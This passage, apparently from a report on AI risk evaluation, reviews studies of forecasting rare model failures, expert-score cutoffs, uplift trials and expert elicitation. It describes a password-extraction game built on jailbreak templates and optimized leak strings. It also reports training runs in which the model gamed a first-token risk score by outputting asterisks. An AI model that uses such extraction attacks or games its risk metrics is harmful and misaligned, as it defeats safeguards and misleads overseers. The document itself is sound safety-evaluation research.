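Three studies from 2026 tested tail methods under harder conditions than a random split of one pool of queries. They fitted tails to small samples, left the riskiest inputs out of the evaluation set, and changed the source of the prompts. All three measured propensities, such as producing toxic text, leaking passwords and giving runaway answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

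### Five checks on a tail shape

Zhou asked whether language models can match in the toxicity of their average and typical bad outputs but still differ in tail shape. Such a difference would matter for forecasts because, in the earlier example, raising ξ from 0 to 0.2 moved the one-in-100,000 level from 8.5 to 22.5 scale units.

Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings. Detoxify, an automated classifier, scored the toxicity of each completion between 0 and 1. Each model completed a prompt only once, so the tail of the scores describes how toxic the completions were but can't show how often a given prompt produces a toxic one.

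Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean scores are equal to within a set tolerance.
2. The averages of their worst 10% of scores are also equal to within a tolerance.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Neither estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the fit threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

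For a pair that passed, Zhou would report a difference in tail shape only if the 95% confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

The minimum of 500 exceedances is too low to detect a difference that small. With *n* exceedances per model, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)√(2/*n*). To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a standard test needs Δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

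*n* ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

For ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, this gives the earlier figure of about 1,570 exceedances per model. Halving Δ to 0.05 quadruples that number. Heavier tails also need more data, with about 5,700 exceedances required at ξ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.10.

Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient, because Zhou's reporting rule is stricter than the standard test. In simulations with known tails, pairs with a true difference of exactly 0.10 met the rule at most about 46% of the time, because roughly half of the estimated differences fell below 0.10. With about 1,500 exceedances per model, power reached 80% only when the true difference was around 0.15.

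### An effect that shrank from 0.28 to 0.009

A pilot run had too few exceedances to estimate ξ reliably. Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the prompts in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared four noise levels, including zero. Each level had 2,000 prompts, so a fit threshold at the 95th percentile left 100 exceedances. The estimate of ξ rose by 0.28, from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 at the second-highest level. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts per level, the estimate rose by 0.009, from 0.907 to 0.916.

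The formula above shows that the pilot result is consistent with sampling error. With 100 exceedances and tails this heavy, the difference between two shape estimates has a standard error of about 0.26, so the apparent effect was barely more than one standard error. There were also four noise levels to choose from, and four independent estimates of the same shape would span almost 0.4 on average, more than the pilot estimates did.

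All four pilot fits nevertheless passed the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the observed exceedances and the fitted curve. The test can't detect an imprecise ξ, because the analyst chose ξ to fit those same exceedances. If a sample happens to contain too many high scores, the estimate of ξ rises and the curve still fits. A pass means only that some generalized Pareto curve is consistent with the data, and many different curves are consistent with 100 exceedances. The test can also miss a real misfit in a sample this small. With 30,000 prompts, it rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for three of the four models.

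### Heavy tails on a bounded scale

Those rejections led Zhou to a second error. With the fit threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But a toxicity score cannot exceed 1. With ξ = 0.9, the excess over the fit threshold grows about eightfold each time cases become ten times rarer, so the fitted curve soon gives scores above 1. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, was −1.01, which describes a nearly uniform distribution ending at the maximum score. About 14% of that model's exceedances scored above 0.9.

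To remove the ceiling on scores, Zhou converted each score *s* to its log-odds, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). On this scale, with the fit threshold at the 99th percentile, all four fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. Their estimates of ξ lay between −0.18 and 0, so they no longer showed heavy tails.

The conversion between scores and log-odds helps explain why they appeared. When *s* is small, its log-odds are close to log *s*, so the score is roughly the exponential of its log-odds. Exponentiating a light-tailed quantity can produce a heavy-tailed one. Most completions scored far below 1, so the upper scores rose like a power law until they neared the ceiling. Like log-odds, Jones and colleagues' score ψ avoids the ceiling. Capability tests usually have a ceiling of 100%, so an analyst who fits a tail to raw percentages could make the same mistake.

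### A difference at only one fit threshold

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five fit thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One comparison looked positive at the 97th percentile, where Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks and their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An analyst who had tried only this threshold could have published the result. Zhou rejected it because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the fit threshold moved.

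The stability check is demanding. Moving the fit threshold from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the exceedances from 900 to 300. Even if the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, this changes the estimate by more than 0.05 nearly 30% of the time. Across both models and both directions, about half of all sound comparisons would fail. Zhou describes the 0.05 tolerance as heuristic. A failure is a good reason to distrust an estimated difference, but it does not show that two tails have the same shape.

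The overall negative result is also only weak evidence that the tails are alike. Zhou chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison after seeing that all four fits passed the goodness-of-fit test there. This left 300 exceedances per model, below the minimum of 500. Only one pair had equivalent means and equivalent averages for the worst tenth. The tail shapes in that pair differed by 0.095, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the true difference could easily be zero or twice as large. Zhou therefore claims only to have detected no difference above 0.10 in the one suitable pair.

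Zhou then rescored the completions by how improbable their words were according to another language model. This score has no ceiling, but the test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model. Many of the highest scores came from stray code, boilerplate and formatting debris. Changing the scale would not fix the poor fit, because the tail mixed different kinds of text. Such a mixture can also mislead forecasts, because a small evaluation set may not include the kind of text that produces the highest scores.

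### Under-prediction on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such failures in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and, for each, calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. They drew evaluation sets of 44 prompts and used the Gumbel-tail line to forecast the highest probability in larger sets, with 200 random draws for each size.

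For all eleven models (270 million to 32 billion parameters), the median forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, so these factors overstate the typical error. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

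In these cases the tail's curvature or missing kinds of prompt must have outweighed the line's usual bias towards over-prediction. The direction of the error can also depend on the evaluation set's size. In a separate test of Qwen3-0.6B with a similar offensive-word score, each deployment set was ten times as large as its evaluation set. The average error was −2.5 slope units with 1,000 evaluation prompts and +0.35 with 5,000. A safety margin learned at one size may therefore be wrong at another.

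Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 evaluation prompts to forecast Qwen3-0.6B's chance of producing an offensive opening on the riskiest of 2,050 deployment prompts. The forecast was about 0.05%, but the actual chance was 3.2%, or 1.8 orders of magnitude higher. They picked this example for its large error, the ninth-largest under-prediction among 40 sets of prompts. The test does not show whether the forecast missed new kinds of request or only unusual wordings. Angell and colleagues found that wording alone can change a probability by orders of magnitude.

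### Evaluating only on mild prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum built a password game to control which inputs were missing. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and tells the model never to reveal it, and each query is an attempt to extract it. The risk score comes from the probability that the reply's first token is the password. Most queries follow four families of moderately effective jailbreak templates. About 0.3% instead contain strings that an algorithm optimized to make this model leak the password. An evaluation set of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of containing none of these strings, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one.

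Even when the evaluation and deployment sets were random draws from the same pool, the mean squared error was 3.08. That is a root-mean-square error of 1.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 57. Schwarzer and Niekum then drew the evaluation set only from the mildest family of templates and the deployment set from all the others. The mean squared error rose to 13.83, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of more than a factor of 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 tests.

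The mild queries gave little indication of how well optimized queries would work. Every mild query had less than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, whereas optimized queries had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. Testing more mild queries would have described the mild tail more precisely without revealing the dangerous one. Average similarity between the two sets is no safeguard either, as their proof about tail gaps showed.

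### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

A better curve cannot recover information missing from the evaluation set, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fitted the usual line to the top ten evaluation scores, measured how far the highest deployment scores lay from it, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared errors. They also penalised changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

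Training can correct an under-prediction either by making the dangerous inputs less effective or by making the evaluation inputs riskier until the line rises to meet the deployment scores. To prevent the latter, Schwarzer and Niekum let through only the training signals that would lower a score. In a test without this restriction, the forecast improved because the model became more dangerous. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

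With the restriction, they trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. The squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.07, so the typical miss fell from a factor of 57 to less than a factor of two. The reported gain of about 60-fold is the average of the ratios from ten training runs. Two simpler methods each reduced the squared error less than sixfold. One trained the model directly to leak less, and the other left the model unchanged and corrected its forecasts with a formula learned from the training passwords.

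The second main experiment used a gridworld, in which a simulated agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so most evaluation sets had no such layouts. Forecastability training reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher rewards reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only when the researchers also applied a learned correction to the forecasts, which brought the reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

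Much of the gain in the password game may have come from compressing the tail. Training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and it can bring the top scores closer together, which makes any line through them more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated this effect in a version of the game with a stricter system prompt. Training cut the squared error 185-fold in that version, but after an adjustment that removed the benefit of compression, the error was five times higher than before training. They treat the adjusted figure as a diagnostic because other adjustments would give other values. A developer may still welcome the compression, since the worst inputs became much less effective.

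They also developed a gentler method that keeps scores near their original values and limits how much their spread can change. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the stricter password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of the gain remained after the adjustment. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. This is better evidence that training can straighten a tail, though the gains are modest.

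The main method also helped when the evaluation set contained only mild queries, reducing the squared error from 13.83 to about 0.46. But it needed samples from the other families during training, so the developer had to anticipate the shift. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test unforeseen shifts. A model trained this way could have a straight tail for known attacks and still be vulnerable to a new attack that the forecast misses.

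### The danger of training against a risk score

A model's risk score can fall without the model becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so training might have taught the model to reveal the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters, before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 in which it appeared only after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none. By the rule of three, the leak rate for these kinds of query could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, and this limit could be higher because many replies shared the same query.

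In Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on WildChat, the forecast error fell in all twelve runs, but the replies became useless. In the models they checked on ordinary prompts, none of the replies was usable, and most consisted of asterisks. These replies scored very well on risk because a string of asterisks never begins with an offensive word. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements that were not used in training.

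### Estimating a rate under declared prompts

Developers often have no sample of deployment prompts to train or test on. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead define an artificial distribution of prompts and estimate how often a model misbehaves on prompts drawn from it. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and answers, so it also works on commercial models. They applied it to answers of at least 20,000 tokens and to answers that almost entirely repeat themselves. These failures are expensive, but they are not dangerous capabilities.

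A separate language model, called the surrogate, determines the prompts. The researchers draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them to 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens. They then replace each point with the nearest token, which gives a string of 40 tokens. The string may not make sense, but its probability is well defined because it comes from a known random process.

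RARETRAP then uses subset simulation, a method that Au and Beck published in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities in engineering. It expresses the probability of a rare event as a product of larger conditional probabilities. The test of Nemotron-Nano-9B, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, shows how it works:

1. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 637 tokens.
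2. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made random changes to the underlying numbers. They accepted changes at rates that preserve the normal distribution, and only if the new answer still had at least 637 tokens. In the new sample, the longest tenth of the answers had at least 1,267 tokens.
3. They repeated the procedure from this higher level, and 93% of the answers in the next sample reached 20,000 tokens.

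The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.93%. Estimating it took 2,800 evaluations, because each round after the first needed 900 new answers.

At this rate, the method has little advantage over plain sampling. A random sample of 2,800 prompts would contain about 26 very long answers, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 20%. The method helps more with rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning set to high, RARETRAP estimated the chance of a very long answer at about 1 in 3,000 after 3,700 evaluations. A plain sample of that size would contain only about one.

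The paper's lowest figure, 200 evaluations, comes from cases that did not need subset simulation. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, the researchers stopped and reported the simple proportion. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, and the other tests took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The researchers also compared RARETRAP with a separate plain sample in four cases. In all four, the average of five runs fell within the sample's 95% confidence interval. They make no claim about accuracy for events much rarer than these.

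### Different surrogates, different probabilities

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of a very long answer ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the open models. Changing the surrogate could also greatly raise or lower the estimate for a single model.

| Model | Behaviour | Estimate with one surrogate | Estimate with another |
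|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Very long answers | 54.5% (itself) | 0.93% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Mistral-7B | Very long answers | 1.9% (itself) | 9.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3-14B | Very long answers | 0.33% (itself) | 0.39% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 5.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

The largest change is nearly 60-fold. If a developer set the cutoff at 1%, Nemotron-Nano-9B would narrowly pass with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate and fail by a wide margin with itself as the surrogate. Both estimates could be accurate, because they describe different sets of prompts. The two estimates for Qwen3-14B, which shares its vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, are close.

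Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Users do not choose tokens near random points in a surrogate's embedding space, so a 1% rate under this distribution does not indicate whether the rate in deployment is high or low. The prompts were unusual enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

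Developers can still use a fixed surrogate to compare models on the same prompts, or to test whether a change to one model has helped, but the size of the difference depends on the surrogate. With one surrogate, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 55 times as high for Qwen3.8-27B as for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. With another, it was 13 times as high. Sampling error may explain part of the gap between these two ratios.

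### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Study | Failure it isolates | What the remedy needs | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The data are too few, or the scale unsuitable, to determine the tail shape | About 1,570 exceedances per model for a difference of 0.10, on a scale without a ceiling | 12 billion parameters |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The evaluation set lacks the riskiest inputs | Samples from the deployment distribution, and the ability to train the model | 32 billion parameters for forecasts, 8 billion for training |
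| Eshra and colleagues | A rate has no clear meaning without a stated set of prompts, and plain sampling seldom reaches the tail | A declared reference distribution | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Each remedy addresses a different problem, so one cannot replace another. If a developer collected 30,000 mild queries in the password game, the estimate of the mild tail's shape would be precise, but the forecast could still be wrong by orders of magnitude. Adding samples of the stronger attacks would address that problem, but with 50 exceedances the tail shape would still be uncertain. Declaring a reference distribution makes a result reproducible, but to apply the result to users, a developer must also show how their prompts differ from the declared ones.

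Most of these methods remain untested at frontier scale. Outside evaluators could seldom use forecastability training, because it requires access to a model's weights and, during training, risk scores for inputs in deployment-sized sets. Eshra and colleagues tested large commercial models, but only for very long answers and with one surrogate. None of the three studies tested a forecast of serious harm from a frontier model, or whether forecastability training works against attackers who adapt to it.

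The shortage of exceedances is even more severe for capabilities. Zhou's sample-size formula follows from general statistics, so it applies to test results as well as toxicity scores. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so fitting a tail to a model's success rates on the top 5% of them would leave about eight exceedances. With so few, the standard test could reliably detect a difference in ξ only if it were at least about 1.4, which is several times the difference between the lightest and heaviest tails in the earlier quantile table.

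## Human studies: cutoffs taken from expert scores, uplift trials and expert judgement

Capability tests have too few hard questions for a tail fit, so developers usually give the test to a group of experts and reduce their scores to a single cutoff. That cutoff depends on how the developer summarizes the scores, how many experts took part, and the conditions they worked under.

### Mean, median, percentile or consensus

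The mean and the median describe a typical expert, and a high percentile describes a strong one. A consensus baseline describes the group, because the evaluator grades the experts' most common answer to each question as if one person had given all the answers. This score can be higher than any individual's. If three experts answer three questions and each misses a different one, each expert scores 67%, but the most common answers score 100%.

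OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra reaches its High level in biology. One is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Test | Experts | Cutoff | What the cutoff represents | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 | 31% | About the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
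| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54% | 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | 80% | Consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether a model outscores experts can depend on how the expert scores are summarized. When OpenAI reported its earlier model o1's results on a multiple-choice test with the same 80% consensus baseline, it gave the median expert's score as 57%. Astra's 63.3% is above that median but well below the consensus baseline.

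Each question in the virology test describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. The 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, a 95th percentile of about 41% and a 99th of about 48%. Astra exceeds all of these, so the choice of percentile makes no difference for it, but it would matter for a model that scored 35%, which would be above a cutoff at the 80th percentile and below one at the 95th.

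OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives 22.1% as the median virologist's score, whereas the Astra card gives it as a mean. The 54% on ProtocolQA is a consensus baseline in the first card and an 80th percentile in the Astra card. Anyone repeating the ProtocolQA baseline with new experts would need to know which of these to calculate.

A cutoff also depends on the set of questions used. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 virology questions that need no image, on which experts scored 21.1%. It reports 279 questions in the full test, while OpenAI's version has 322. The 80th percentile may fall at a different score on each set.

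### What twelve experts can show

A small panel may include nobody who reaches the percentile a developer wants. The table gives the chance of this for the three panel sizes above and for a panel of 59, assuming the experts are drawn at random from everyone with the relevant training.

| Experts | None reaches the true 80th percentile | None reaches the true 95th | None reaches the true 99th |
|---|---|---|---|
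| 12 | 7% | 54% | 89% |
| 19 | 1.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 36 | 0.03% | 16% | 70% |
| 59 | under 0.01% | 5% | 55% |

A developer needs 14 experts to be 95% confident that at least one reaches the 80th percentile, 59 for the 95th and 299 for the 99th.

Having one expert above the chosen percentile is still not enough to locate it. With twelve experts, the sample's 80th percentile falls at roughly the tenth-lowest score. By the mathematics of ranked samples, that score has a 95% chance of lying between the 52nd and 95th percentiles of all such experts. The 36.4% cutoff on TroubleshootingBench could therefore be the score of an ordinary expert or of one in the top 5%. There is also about a 44% chance that the tenth-lowest score is above the true 80th percentile. That error is unsafe because a model could then match an expert in the top fifth and still score below the cutoff.

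The virology panel is three times as large, but the range is still wide. If the score at the 78th percentile was the 28th-lowest of the 36, its true position is probably between the 61st and 88th percentiles. Partial pooling with a larger proxy panel could narrow these ranges if its members resemble the experts of interest.

### Who takes the test, and how hard they try

Expert panels are seldom random samples. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI recruited scientists with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work, a group that may include few leading specialists. If the recruits for a test like the virology test scored 5 points lower on average (an invented figure) than the experts a developer had in mind, and both groups had a standard deviation of 11 points, the recruits' 80th percentile would be only about the 65th percentile of the intended group.

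Low motivation and tight time limits both lower the cutoff, for example when a tired expert skips the difficult questions. Models then exceed it sooner than they should, which gives the developer a false alarm. Generous time limits and a bonus for right answers raise the cutoff, so an evaluator who changes either one changes what "80th percentile" means, even if the questions stay the same.

Some evaluators may ask specialists only about their own fields, which raises the expert scores. A model that has to answer every question is then compared with many specialists combined, and it could fall below the cutoff even if it knows more across the whole test than any one of them.

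This design also leaves fewer questions per person, which makes luck more important. If each virologist answered 20 questions (again an invented figure) at an accuracy of about 22%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 9 points, which is most of the 11 observed. Some people would score near the top partly because they happened to get questions they knew. With that luck removed, the 80th percentile of real ability would be about 27.5%, lower than the 31% cutoff. This error would shrink with more questions per expert but not with more experts.

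### Trials that measure the help itself

Even a perfect estimate of expert performance leaves open whether a model helps anyone do harm. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it, and a trial can measure it by giving the model to only some of the participants. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define an uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the person adds anything. Their review of public trials includes these:

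| Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans to acquire bioweapons (Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card) | Not given | 2.1 |
| Drafting plans to acquire bioweapons (Anthropic, Claude 4 system card) | Not given | Opus 4: 2.5; Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 |
| Reconstructing a virus (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5's system card) | Not given | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |
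| Acquiring an infectious virus (Anthropic) | 24, with 8 per condition | No figure, not significant |
| Research tasks for creating a biological threat (OpenAI) | 100, with 25 per condition | 1.15, not significant |
| Planning bioweapon attacks | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, although Vaccaro and colleagues describe the two tasks in the same words. Only the higher figure was statistically significant. With a cutoff of 2, the model would have been above the threshold in one trial and below it in the other. The trials with a published ratio required participants to produce plans, answers or other work that graders could score, so they provide little evidence about hands-on laboratory work.

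### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public test of bench work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

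The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus, which is commonly used to deliver genes. The researchers stated each goal but gave no protocol, and participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

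The main outcome was success at all three of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, one more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99.

Other results suggested a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend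 that isn't statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pools information across all five tasks and their participants, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though five tasks provide little information about how much uplift varies between tasks.

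### No effect and a worrying effect in one interval

An uplift of 1 means the AI models made no difference. The pooled interval contains 1, so the trial did not establish that the models help. It also contains 2, so the models could still double novices' success on a typical task. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a log scale, the chance that uplift is at least twofold is about one in eight.

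A developer who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" is therefore mistaken, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests to prevent this error. In these tests, researchers state in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, and claim safety only if the whole interval lies below it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. Hong and colleagues' pooled interval would pass with a limit of 5 but fail with a limit of 2, so the result depends on how much uplift researchers judge to be dangerous.

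The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to tell those rates apart. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard one-sided test would need about 350 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power, which would require even more people, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

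The uplift ratio also depends on how hard the task is. In the cell-culture task, 55% of people succeeded without AI models, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. A limit of 5 can be reached only when fewer than one person in five succeeds unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds unaided and someone does with the model, as a sign of a new capability. But a small trial could easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. In an unaided group of eight with a true success rate of 6.6%, there is a 58% chance that nobody succeeds.

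### Strong on the screen, weaker at the bench

Computer-based trials have shown much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices sets of biology questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they often beat the experts. Both studies used models from 2025, but the people and tasks differed, so the gap between fourfold and 1.4-fold can't be attributed to laboratory work alone.

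Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and reagents, and people who used them requested the right materials no more often than the others. The second is that participants got less out of the models than a skilled user would have. Four in ten never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

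The result makes it less likely that a model that passes an expert-based cutoff has also reached the corresponding capability threshold. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models gave novices no large, clear advantage in the laboratory. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence of large uplift for novices. It may be better evidence that a model helps trained people, who can spot a wrong answer, but the trial did not include any trained people.

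Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. This probably made success easier in both groups. Newer models, better interfaces and more experienced users could all increase the benefit of using a model. As of October 2026, no randomized laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published.

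### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a real weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is safe but meant to require similar skills. Hong and colleagues used adeno-associated virus as their proxy. The uplift they measured applies to a dangerous virus only if AI models help equally with both. Making a dangerous virus might involve a step that models explain badly, or one that novices could never manage without them.

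Vaccaro and colleagues propose to test this assumption by describing each task with 18 numbers, which cover the thinking, knowledge, resources and risks involved. A formula turns two of these descriptions into a similarity score. Researchers would then check whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on other safe tasks within a set range of similarity. They could extend a finding to less similar tasks only if the out-of-sample R² was above 0.25, meaning the proxy explained more than a quarter of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

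That requirement is lenient, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical prediction error is still 87% as large as it would be if researchers ignored the proxy and guessed the average. The paper's appendix sets a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.06 and leaves 97% of the error.

The appendix also includes a worked example, in which a plan to make a harmless protein stands in for a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. The two tasks have a similarity score of 0.78, and a formula with coefficients chosen for illustration gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The same coefficients give a 68% chance for a pair of tasks with a similarity of zero, so researchers would have to estimate real coefficients before using the formula.

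That needs a lot of data. If the true correlation between uplift on paired tasks is 0.7, researchers would need about 41 pairs before a 95% interval excluded correlations below 0.5, even if they measured every uplift exactly. Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial covered five tasks. However many safe pairs researchers collect, predicting uplift on a dangerous task still means extrapolating beyond the data, much as a tail forecast does.

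Because trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using a regression fitted to earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This would give a benchmark cutoff an empirical basis, which expert percentiles lack. The obstacle is again the small number of trials. Few have published both a sample size and a ratio, and repeated results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by more than the results for some pairs of models.

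### Asking experts for the probability of harm

Where nobody can run a trial, researchers can ask experts to estimate the effect. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this for only one step, creating and deploying malware, of a criminal group's attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

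The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. Each has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. Murray and colleagues chose five exercises with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model, assuming this was the hardest exercise the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise to answer alone, discuss their answers in one of two panels, and revise them.

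Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model able to solve the whole benchmark. The averages below, calculated from the individual final answers, show how much the two groups differed.

| Hardest exercise solved, by first solve time | Group A | Group B |
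|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought real attacks are much messier than exercises and few criminals know how to use a model well. If a developer treated a 40% chance of success as dangerous, Group A's answers would put the cutoff at about the 42-minute exercise, and Group B's would put it beyond the 244-minute one.

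The overall average of 48% for the 244-minute exercise hides this disagreement, since three experts answered 55 or 60% and the other two answered 33%. The experts also discussed their answers in two groups, which made them less independent, so their five answers are closer to two opinions than to five. The groups' averages for that exercise were about 18 points apart before discussion and 25 points apart afterwards, because each group had moved towards its own view.

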